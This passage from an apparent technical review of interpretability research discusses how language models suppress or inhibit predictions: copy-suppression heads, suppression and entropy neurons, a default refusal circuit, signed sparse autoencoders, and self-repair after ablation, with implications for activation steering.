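| Output at step 3,000 | −1.34 | −0.25 | not measured |
| Output at the end | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |

In the two smaller models, the suppressing head was almost inactive when accuracy was lowest and became active within the next 1,000 steps. For the largest model, Dahiya and Blondin measured the head only at the low point and at the end, so the data don't show when it became active.

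Like L10H7, these heads suppress a name from earlier in the sentence, but they suppress the wrong name, "John", while L10H7 suppresses the right one. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether their heads respond to the model's predictions as L10H7 does, but they found that the heads depend partly on signs of repetition. When they replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output for a sentence without a repeated name, the 160M head's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68, and the other two heads also attended to it less.

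Copying was already hurting performance at the low point. Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads that favoured the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences with no repeated name. The gap between the right and wrong names improved by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. When the researchers changed only the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads promoted the new name instead, which shows that the heads were copying.

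Dahiya and Blondin also gave each early model the fully trained weights of its suppressing head and left everything else unchanged.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Gap with the trained head | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Gap at the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Accuracy with the trained head | 69% | 89% | 81% |

Transplanting one head closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%. Strengthening the early head hardly helped. Multiplying its output by 16 raised accuracy in the 160M model only from 31.7% to 36.3%, because the head had not yet learned to attend to the repeated name.

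In the 410M model, adding the trained weights of eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of the distance closed from 68% to 88%. In the fully trained models, replacing the suppressing head's output with an average reduced the gap by about half or more, but accuracy stayed between 78% and 99%. These models therefore use both promotion and suppression, and suppression makes their preference for the right name much stronger.

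The dip also appeared in nine other versions of the 160M model, which had different random seeds, initial weights or orders of training data. All fell below 50%, to an average of 27.7%. But the dip affected only how the model ranked the two names. At the original 160M model's low point, the most likely next word was neither name in 98.7% of cases, and the model's loss on general text kept improving throughout.

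This order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct excessive copying, but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first, but they show that a simple imbalance in the training data can produce a similar dip. They trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In at least 90% of the sequences, the right answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance at some point. A model trained mostly on copying apparently learns to copy first and learns the exceptions later.

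The pattern extends to some other cases. In two GPT-2 models from another research group, the suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500, when the models preferred the wrong name, but had a large effect by the end of training. On a factual task where a recently mentioned wrong answer competes with the right one, accuracy fell from 57% to 8% and then rose to 92%, and the suppressing head was nearly inactive during the dip. A test of subject-verb agreement showed no such reversal.

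### Conditional and constant suppression

The attention head L10H7 suppresses a word only if the model is already predicting it and it appears earlier in the text. A subtracted steering vector makes the same change everywhere. This suggests that steering by suppression would do less unnecessary damage if it also depended on what the model was about to write, but this is an inference because none of these researchers compared the head with a steering vector.

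Suppose the model is choosing among three candidates with logits of 2, 1 and 0, as in the breakfast example. After "All's fair in love and", the candidates are "love", "war" and "hate". After "They fell in", they are "love", "line" and "step", and "love" hasn't appeared before. The table compares lowering the logit for "love" by 2 everywhere with lowering it only when the word has already appeared.

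| | "war" after "All's fair in love and" | "love" after "They fell in" |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Constant suppression | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Copy suppression | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Both kinds of suppression fix the first sentence, but constant suppression spoils the second. Gated removal would probably spoil it too, since the activation also points toward "love" when "love" is the right word. Copy suppression doesn't change the second sentence because it also requires the word to have already appeared.

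McDougall and colleagues tested whether the head depends on earlier predictions. On the name task, they replaced the signal that L10H7 and L11H10 receive from the Name Movers with one from a sentence with unrelated names. The two heads normally attend more to the right name, but after this change they attended about equally to the right and wrong names. When the researchers instead strengthened the signal for the right name, the heads attended to it more. The suppression therefore grows as the prediction gets stronger and disappears when the prediction does, which makes copy suppression one source of self-repair.

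Heads that promote words are also conditional. A Name Mover copies "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another, depending on which name the rest of the network has marked. The comparison therefore favours conditional steering over constant steering for both promotion and suppression, but it gives no reason to prefer suppression.

A condition can also be unsuited to the task. Earlier researchers called L10H7 and L11H10 "factual recall heads" because these heads help GPT-2 resist false statements. If a prompt says that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then repeats the start of the sentence, the model tends to answer "Indonesian". When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word, the share of true answers rose to about 50%.

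Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the effect in GPT-2 with both the original and reworded sentences. With very large multipliers, the model increasingly gave neither the true answer nor the false one. When the prompt contained a true statement instead, strengthening the same heads suppressed the true answer, which showed that the heads were responding to repetition rather than falsehood. Someone who strengthened them to make a model more truthful would get good results on a test made up only of false statements, but would make the model worse at using correct information from a document.

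## Neurons and features that suppress, and how much of a prediction they oppose

L10H7 is a single attention head in a small model, so we can't infer from it how common suppression is. Studies of whole models have reached very different answers, partly because researchers use "negative" to mean three different things.

A negative contribution is the amount by which one component lowers one token's logit at one point in a text. Suppose a neuron responds to espresso machines by adding 1.5 to the logit for "coffee" and −0.3 to the logit for "tea". The −0.3 is a negative contribution, even though the neuron's main effect is to promote "coffee". Nearly every active component lowers the logits of many tokens because its output vector happens to point away from their unembedding vectors.

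A suppressing component is one whose main effect, across many texts, is to lower the logits of particular words, as L10H7 does.

One part of a model inhibits another when activity in the first makes the second less active. A feature for late evening might switch off a feature that promotes "coffee" without changing any logit directly. Inhibition can also make an output more likely, if the part it switches off was making that output less likely.

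A large total of negative contributions is therefore poor evidence that there are suppressing components, and a list of contributions to the logits may not show inhibition at all.

### Neurons that lower the scores of related words

Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks work mainly by promotion, but when they searched for concepts, they looked only at the words that each neuron promotes most. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked at the tokens that each neuron suppresses as well as those it promotes. They calculated how much each neuron's output vector raises or lowers every token's logit in five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights.

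Many neurons in the later layers strongly affect the logits of a small set of related tokens and leave the rest of the vocabulary almost unchanged. Prediction neurons raise the logits of such a set, for instance the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of their set, for instance tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest, for instance separating tokens that begin with a space from tokens that don't.

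Two statistics identify these neurons automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme values, and skew shows whether those values are mostly positive or negative. A neuron with high kurtosis and negative skew is a suppression neuron.

Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network onward, until a sudden shift toward suppression neurons at the very end. All five versions had this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters largely did too. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended the earlier conclusion to say that late feed-forward blocks both promote and suppress, and that the model seems to make positive predictions first and adjust them afterwards.

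Neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, were active far more often when the next token belonged to that set than when it didn't. Gurnee and colleagues propose that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons would then each give a somewhat unreliable estimate, and their sum would be better than any one of them. The researchers inferred this from when the neurons were active. They didn't test whether the model's probabilities become less accurate without these neurons.

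This finding matters for steering because researchers often label a neuron by the texts that activate it. A neuron that suppresses years would probably be labeled "years", and someone who turned it up to make the model mention years more often would have the opposite effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that inhibit attention heads. A head's attention over the text has to sum to 1, and heads often put all of it on the marker at the start. In GPT-2 Medium, the typical head's output from this marker was about 19 times smaller than its average output from other tokens, so attending to the marker nearly turns the head off. When the researchers deleted the signal from one neuron in layer 4 to one head in layer 5, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. Such a neuron could inhibit either a head that promotes words or one that suppresses them.

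### Neurons that lower confidence

Entropy neurons make a model less confident without acting on any particular set of words. Just before the unembedding, layer normalisation subtracts the residual stream's mean and divides the result by its length, up to a constant. An entropy neuron can therefore shrink all the logits together by adding a long vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores.

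If this vector is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and 1.73 times as long, the total length doubles and the logits halve. In the breakfast example, the probabilities would change as follows.

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of 2, 1 and 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The ranking stays the same, but the distribution is flatter, so its entropy is higher. Gurnee and colleagues found this when they fixed one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium at high values. Another neuron wrote in nearly the opposite direction and made the model more confident.

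*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in its input have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions. To test whether they act through the normalisation, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the normalisation factor held fixed. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it.

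Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models from several families, including Llama 2 7B. These neurons made predictions worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong, as hedging would. They also lowered the model's confidence when it was about to continue a repeated sequence.

Entropy neurons suppress whichever word is most likely, which in the example is "coffee". Their direct contributions to the logits are close to zero, so they hardly appear in a sum that treats the normalisation factor as fixed.

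The result on repeated sequences suggested that entropy neurons restrain copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy the context ("Italy"), answer from memory ("France") or give neither answer. The researchers replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their averages and recorded which answers changed.

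When 12 neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, were ablated, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory switched to the context, against 0.3% when random neurons were ablated. Of the answers from memory, only 0.4% switched to the context, against 0.2% with random neurons. Of the answers copied from the context, 0.3% switched to memory. The neurons therefore seem to suppress copying a little, mainly where the model had no clear answer. In Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, ablating such neurons changed more answers than ablating about 99% of random sets of the same size. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, the figure was 91% to 93%.

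The small effect is less surprising because entropy neurons change the model's confidence mostly without changing how it ranks tokens. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most likely token as the model's answer, so they could detect a change in confidence only if it also changed which token ranked first. Comparing the probabilities of "Italy" and "France" would have been a more sensitive test.

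### A refusal that is on by default

The clearest example of inhibition between features concerns whether a model attempts an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks using interpretable features, and traced which features raised or lowered others on particular prompts. They then checked these findings by changing the features' activity in the original model.

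When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can't find a record of this person. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are on by default when the assistant is about to reply. "Known entity" features respond to familiar names and switch off the "can't answer" features.

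A simple formula shows the logic. Let k be the activity of the known-entity features and c the activity of the can't-answer features:

c = max(0, 3 − 2k)

For Michael Batkin, k is 0, so c stays at its default of 3 and the model declines to answer. For Michael Jordan, k might be 2, which lowers c to 0 and lets the model answer. The numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues describe this structure.

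Turning up the known-entity features on the Batkin question, or turning down the features for an unknown name or for being unable to answer, led the model to output quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. This answer was made up, because switching off the refusal gave the model no information about Batkin.

The same failure can happen without any intervention, when the model has learned a name but not the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to the name activating the known-entity features, which switched off the refusal. Turning these features down suppressed the made-up answer.

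This circuit makes it hard to classify an intervention as promotion or suppression. Turning up the known-entity features both suppresses the refusal and promotes a false answer. The inhibition is conditional, like copy suppression, and it fails when its condition is misleading. A familiar name usually means that the model can answer correctly, much as repetition, the condition for copy suppression, is sometimes a sign of error.

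The evidence comes from a small number of prompts, and the second network only approximately reproduces the original. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders to compare known and unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. Some features responded to entities the model could recall facts about, and others to entities it couldn't. Adding the direction for unknown entities to the chat version of the smaller model made it refuse to answer nearly every question, including those about known entities. Adding the direction for known entities made it more likely to invent facts about unknown ones.

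These features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before any chat training. This suggests that chat training connected refusal to a distinction the model could already make. The experiments support the link between recognition and refusal, but they don't establish that refusal is on by default in Gemma.

### How much of the model pushes against its own prediction

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up all the contributions to a predicted token, whatever the components' roles, in 18 models. Six were trained for the study, and twelve, with up to 7 billion parameters, came from other developers. The components were individual neurons and the individual channels of attention heads. Each head typically has 64 or more channels. Across the models, the contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net contribution for it.

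The contributions against a token are being compared with the net contribution, so they can be several times larger than the net and still be smaller than the contributions for the token. If the net is 1 and the contributions against the token total 7, the contributions for it must total 8. In the study's main model, which has the same design as GPT-2 Small, the totals on this scale were about 20 against and 21 for.

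Because so much cancels, the number of components needed to account for a prediction depends on how the total is calculated. Suppose three components add 5, 4 and 1 to a token's logit, 100 others add 0.5 each, and another 100 subtract 0.5 each. The net is 10, the positive contributions total 60, and the total ignoring signs is 110. The table shows how many components it takes to reach 90% of each total, starting with the largest. It also gives Oskin's results for the main model, which has 46,080 components.

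| Total to reach | Invented example | Main model (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 2 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 91 | 11,974 |
| All contributions without signs | 181 | 23,971 |

Signed counting reaches its target quickly because it assumes that the remaining contributions cancel. They do cancel in the sum, but that doesn't show whether they are irrelevant. The 100 components that subtract 0.5 could be background activity or real suppression of the output.

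Oskin therefore also removed the components with the largest contributions. This changed the prediction, typically after 13 removals, while removing the same number at random rarely did. Oskin also searched for small sets of components that could produce the prediction when all others at that position were set to zero. The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of eight components, while eight random components never produced the prediction. Oskin left out the 12% of predictions for which the token's initial vector was enough by itself.

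To test whether opposition is stronger against a rival answer, Oskin collected pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words, X at one and Y at the other. If the model rejects words by suppressing them, opposition to X should be unusually strong at the position where the model predicts Y. Oskin compared X with another word from the model's top fifty candidates and a random word from the vocabulary. The table gives the contributions against each word divided by the contributions for it.

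| | The losing word | Another candidate | A random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The model's components opposed the losing word no more than they opposed other candidates. Their net contribution to its logit was still positive in at least 95% of pairs, and the word lost because their contribution to the winner was larger, typically by three to five logits. Removing the eight components that lowered the losing word most raised its logit by about as much as the same operation did for another candidate. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that a leading word usually loses its place because another overtakes it.

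Oskin interprets most of the opposition as a result of carrying information from layer to layer and keeping many concepts separate in the same vector. In the main model, about three quarters of the total on each side came from components' average activity, which is the same for any text. The share was about half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the Gemma and Qwen models. Excluding this constant part didn't change the comparison between the losing word and other candidates.

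A second piece of evidence is that a fixed matrix, applied to the vector entering a layer, accounted for 74% of the length of what a typical layer of the main model adds. In squared length, the usual basis for explained variance, the figure is about 55%, so a substantial part of each layer's output depends on the text in a more complicated way. When Oskin replaced a single layer's output with the matrix's prediction, the model chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases.

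These results are strong evidence against reading the sevenfold figure as a measure of deliberate suppression. They are weaker evidence that suppressing components are rare, because the test could miss several kinds:

- A suppression neuron that responds to all plausible years would lower the losing year and the other candidates alike, so comparing them would hide its effect.
- An attention head such as L10H7 spreads its output over 64 channels, and removing the eight most negative components may remove only part of it.
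- Oskin did not select the pairs for repetition, so they may include few cases of copy suppression.
- The contributions count only direct effects on the logits, so they leave out inhibition between features and nearly all of what entropy neurons do.

A neuron's effect on a word also depends on the sign of its activation. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative, and a negative activation multiplied by a vector that points away from a word raises that word's logit. Of the components that carried predictions, 48% in Llama 3.2 1B and 47% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B had negative activations. Oskin's predictions of the effect of amplifying these components, based on their output vectors alone, were right only 4% and 11% of the time. Taking the sign of the activation into account raised accuracy over all components to 96% and 97%. Someone who steers by amplifying a neuron therefore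 needs to know the sign of its activation as well as the words its vector favours.

### A language model with signed weights

*Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether inhibition is useful, by allowing it in a part of the model where it was previously impossible. Backpack models store several fixed "sense" vectors for each word. To predict the next token, a Backpack adds up the sense vectors of the words so far, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the context. In the original design these weights can't be negative, so the model can ignore a sense in a given context but can't subtract it.

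The new version calculates two sets of non-negative weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts one from the other:

weight = A₁ − λA₂

Each set sums to 1 over the words so far, and λ controls the strength of inhibition. The model learns λ for each sense. The average λ grew from 0.5 to 0.85 in the main training run and was still rising at the end. Shorter runs that started at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all ended between 0.66 and 0.75, so training rather than the starting value determined the level.

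The word "bank" illustrates the result. The table gives the weights of two of its senses in each model.

| | River context | Financial context |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights, finance sense | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Signed weights, river sense | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Non-negative weights, finance sense | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Non-negative weights, river sense | 0.07 | 0.06 |

In a financial text, the signed model counts the river sense against its prediction, while the original can only give it a small weight. Signed weights lowered perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52, compared with 21.09 for an ordinary transformer of about the same size. In control experiments, roughly three quarters of the improvement came from the negative weights. However, a different formula that also allowed negative weights brought no improvement, so subtraction wasn't enough by itself. The advantage shrank from 4.4% to 2.5% as the models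 grew from 70 to 350 million parameters.

Removing the negative weights from the trained 70-million-parameter model raised its perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but a model trained without them from the start had a perplexity only about one point higher than the original. The original model depended on inhibition because its other parts had developed along with it, while the model trained without inhibition learned a different solution. The damage from ablating a component therefore reflects how much a particular model relies on it, which can be far more than the task requires.

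The damage was slightly larger after words with one meaning than after words with eight or more, so it wasn't concentrated on ambiguous words like "bank". Inhibition seems to be a general part of how this model combines words, and choosing between senses is only one of its uses.

Attention heads in ordinary transformers can already subtract, because the vectors they write can point in any direction, so these models don't necessarily need more inhibition. When Skianis and colleagues used the same subtraction in an ordinary transformer's attention, perplexity fell only from 21.09 to 21.00.

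They also ran a small steering experiment. For each of 20 professions, they found the sense that most strongly favoured either "he" or "she" over the other, and set its weight to zero or made it negative. They measured bias as the average gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she", and side effects as the KL divergence for all other words. The table gives the results for models with 170 million parameters.

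| | Bias | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative model, no change | 1.74 | none |
| Non-negative model, sense removed | 1.20 | 0.052 |
| Non-negative model, sense made negative | 1.19 | 0.173 |
| Signed model, no change | 1.92 | none |
| Signed model, sense removed | 1.38 | 0.015 |
| Signed model, sense made negative | 1.16 | 0.056 |

Going from removal to a negative weight reduced bias further only in the model that had learned to use negative weights. In the other, non-negative model, it more than tripled the side effects for almost no benefit. This suggests that subtraction works better in networks that have learned to handle negative values, and that removal is preferable in others. The pattern was similar at 350 million parameters, but at 70 million the non-negative model had the better balance of bias and side effects. Skianis and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each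 model at each size, so chance could explain some of the differences.

### Why sparse autoencoders can hide opposing features

The features in most sparse autoencoders can't be negative either. If d is a feature's direction and x is the activation, a simplified version of the usual rule is

feature = max(0, d·x)

A reading of −3 along d therefore gives the same feature value as a reading of 0. If the direction distinguishes "pressure too high" from "pressure too low", the autoencoder needs two features, one for d and one for −d, and nothing in its dictionary marks them as a pair. A zero on the "too high" feature could mean that the pressure is normal, too low or not mentioned.

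*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) allows a single feature to take both signs. The feature stays at zero when its reading is close to zero and becomes positive or negative when the reading passes a learned threshold in either direction. The table compares the two designs with a threshold of 1 and omits the rescaling that the method also learns.

| Reading along d | Two non-negative features | One signed feature |
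|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 and 3 | −3 |

Signed autoencoders with 16,384 features reconstructed activations from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters about as well as non-negative autoencoders with 32,768 features, and far fewer of their features never became active. Depending on the model and the part of the network, between 4% and 77% of the signed features were measurably active in both directions.

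However, judges who did not know which method had produced these features could rarely name a contrast between the texts at a feature's two ends. The same was true of the other autoencoders tested, including pairs of non-negative features that pointed in nearly opposite directions. The signed autoencoder apparently saves space by storing unrelated concepts at opposite ends of one direction.

Subtracting a feature past zero during steering may therefore bring in something unrelated instead of the concept's opposite. For example, subtracting a publishing concept promoted "breakpoints". But Wieciech and colleagues found that a signed feature could push the model's behaviour in both directions, while a pair of seemingly opposite non-negative features could not. So the negative end affects the model's behaviour even when nobody can name what it represents.

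Signed features would not make inhibition visible, though. In the refusal circuit, the known-entity features are active and the can't-answer features are at zero because something has switched them off. A list of active features therefore omits them, and researchers can find them only by tracing the connections between features or by changing one feature and watching the others.

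## Whether the rest of the network undoes suppression

When researchers ablate part of a model, later parts often change in ways that restore some of the lost output. This partial recovery is called self-repair. If later layers counteract removals but not additions, suppression needs more force than promotion to have the same effect. If they counteract both equally, self-repair gives no reason to prefer either method.

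### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the first known case in the name task. When they ablated the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads took over some of the copying. The researchers suspected that these backups developed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks with spare components.

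In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a particular athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output for other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer this way, a later attention layer raised the logit of the model's top word more than before, and late feed-forward blocks that normally lower this logit lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

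McGrath and colleagues describe the two changes with a simple model in which a component contributes x to the output and a later one contributes f:

- Erasure: f = −x, so the later component always cancels the earlier one.
- Backup: f = 0 as long as x has its normal value, and otherwise f equals that normal value.

With either erasure or a backup, removing x leaves the output unchanged. With erasure, doubling x would also leave it unchanged, so promotion and suppression would both fail. A backup that only replaces missing signals would be a problem specifically for suppression.

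Both kinds of change seem to occur on the name task. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the right answer changed. The two heads that perform copy suppression accounted for 39% of the total change, because they had little to suppress without the Name Movers' prediction. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which also copy names but attend to a name less when the Name Movers are already copying it.

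### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the right word's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

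Rushing and Nanda identified layer normalisation as one cause. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation, which divides by that length, enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation enlarges the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × 9.5, or 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. They estimated very roughly that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

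In steering, projection removal shortens the stream at the layer where it is applied, whereas adding or subtracting a long vector usually lengthens it. Normalisation would therefore offset some of the effect of projection removal on the model's top word, but probably not the effect of strong subtraction.

They call the other cause anti-erasure. Suppose a component adds x to a word's logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. Ablating the first component also removes the −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. It looks as if the model repaired 0.7x of the loss, but the later component has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there.

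If the opposition is proportional, it also weakens promotion. Doubling the first component's contribution to 2x brings the later one's to −1.4x, so the logit again changes by only 0.3x, from 0.3x to 0.6x.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last feed-forward layer. When they ablated one head in Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

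An ablation tests only one change to a component, so it can't show whether the rest of the network responds in proportion to the change. A backup that switches on when a signal disappears could produce the same result as a component that always opposes the signal. Distinguishing them requires varying the signal gradually.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. The researchers kept the pairs that a model judged correctly and measured the gap between the average logits of the right and wrong answers, counting several spellings of "true" and "false".

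In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of this gap. The researchers call them the core. Let a be a core neuron's activity on one version of a statement, a′ its activity on the other version, and m the midpoint between them. A dose of λ sets the neuron's activity to

m + λ(a − a′)/2

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 on the true version and 1 on the false version. These numbers are invented.

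| Dose λ | Meaning | Activity on true version | Activity on false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untouched | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Signal halved | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | Neutral | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | Signal reversed | 1 | 5 |

Only the difference between the two versions carries information about truth, so the neutral activity here is 3, not 0. Setting the neuron to 0 would be a dose of −1.5 on the true version, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of 1.5 on the false version, which strengthens it. Replacing the activity with an average gives a dose closer to 0, but still not 0 on many pairs. Replacing it with the activity on a random prompt gives a random dose. Some of the noise in earlier studies could come from these uncontrolled doses.

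Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 directions that come after the core, mostly the output vectors of single neurons. Using the weights alone, they had chosen directions that strongly raise or lower the logits of words related to truth or falsehood. To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activity with its activity on the other version of the statement at the same dose, and recorded how much the gap between the answers shrank. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it.

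The contributions approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A direction with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a γ that differed reliably from zero.

| Model | Directions tested | Counterweights | Relays | No reliable response |
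|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 81 | 52 | 16 | 13 |

These counts don't show how common counterweights are in a whole model, because the selection covered only directions with recognisable words about truth.

The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a direction's full range. A backup that switched on only after the signal fell below some level would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so the result shows that the response is smooth, but another smooth curve might fit about as well.

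Evidence also suggests that the opposition exists before anyone intervenes. Ahmad and colleagues calculated from the weights how closely a core neuron's output vector aligns with the weights through which a later direction reads the residual stream. Better-aligned directions tended to have a larger absolute γ, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Changes in the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three directions they checked.

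The law can also account for components that look like backups. For example, a head with an "own" of 1 and a γ of −1 contributes 0 in the untouched model and 1 when the signal is neutral, so it seems to switch on after an ablation even though it follows the same line throughout. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

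### Pushes in both directions

As another invented example of how a counterweight affects steering, suppose the core contributes 4λ to the gap between the answers and a counterweight contributes 0.5 − λ.

| Dose | Core | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

From a dose of 0, a push of 0.5 in either direction changes the core's contribution by 2 but the total by only 1.5, so the counterweight weakens both pushes by 25%. A relay would strengthen both by equal fractions.

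This suggests that self-repair is no reason to expect suppression to work worse than promotion within a neuron's normal range of activity. That is an inference from the law. Ahmad and colleagues didn't set out to compare the two, but their experiments include both, since reversing the core's signal suppresses the answer "true" on true statements and promotes it on false ones. For three of the models, they report how much one prominent counterweight's contribution rose between the untouched model and full reversal.

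| Model | "True" suppressed | "True" promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.89 | 1.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.36 | 2.37 |

The counterweight in Gemma opposed suppression more than promotion, while the one in Qwen opposed them equally and the one in Llama hardly opposed either. When the researchers fitted true and false statements separately, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.83. Directions with a strong response on one kind of statement therefore usually had a strong response on the other, but responses could still be consistently larger for one kind. There are only two answers, so suppressing "true" also promotes "false", and the test can't fully separate suppression from promotion.

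Whole layers also oppose changes in both directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels the output of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

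To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly as they scaled the output up, and shrank as they scaled it down. When they removed the output completely, the next layer wrote in the missing output's direction and partly restored it. This effect was strongest in early layers. The researchers caution that the restoration may come from a separate mechanism, because such extreme changes don't occur in normal use.

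The correction also depends on the direction. The next layer almost completely cancelled some parts of a layer's output, while others grew by about half. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the choice of steering vector could matter more than its sign, since the next layer would cancel some vectors but not others.

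### What changes at high strength

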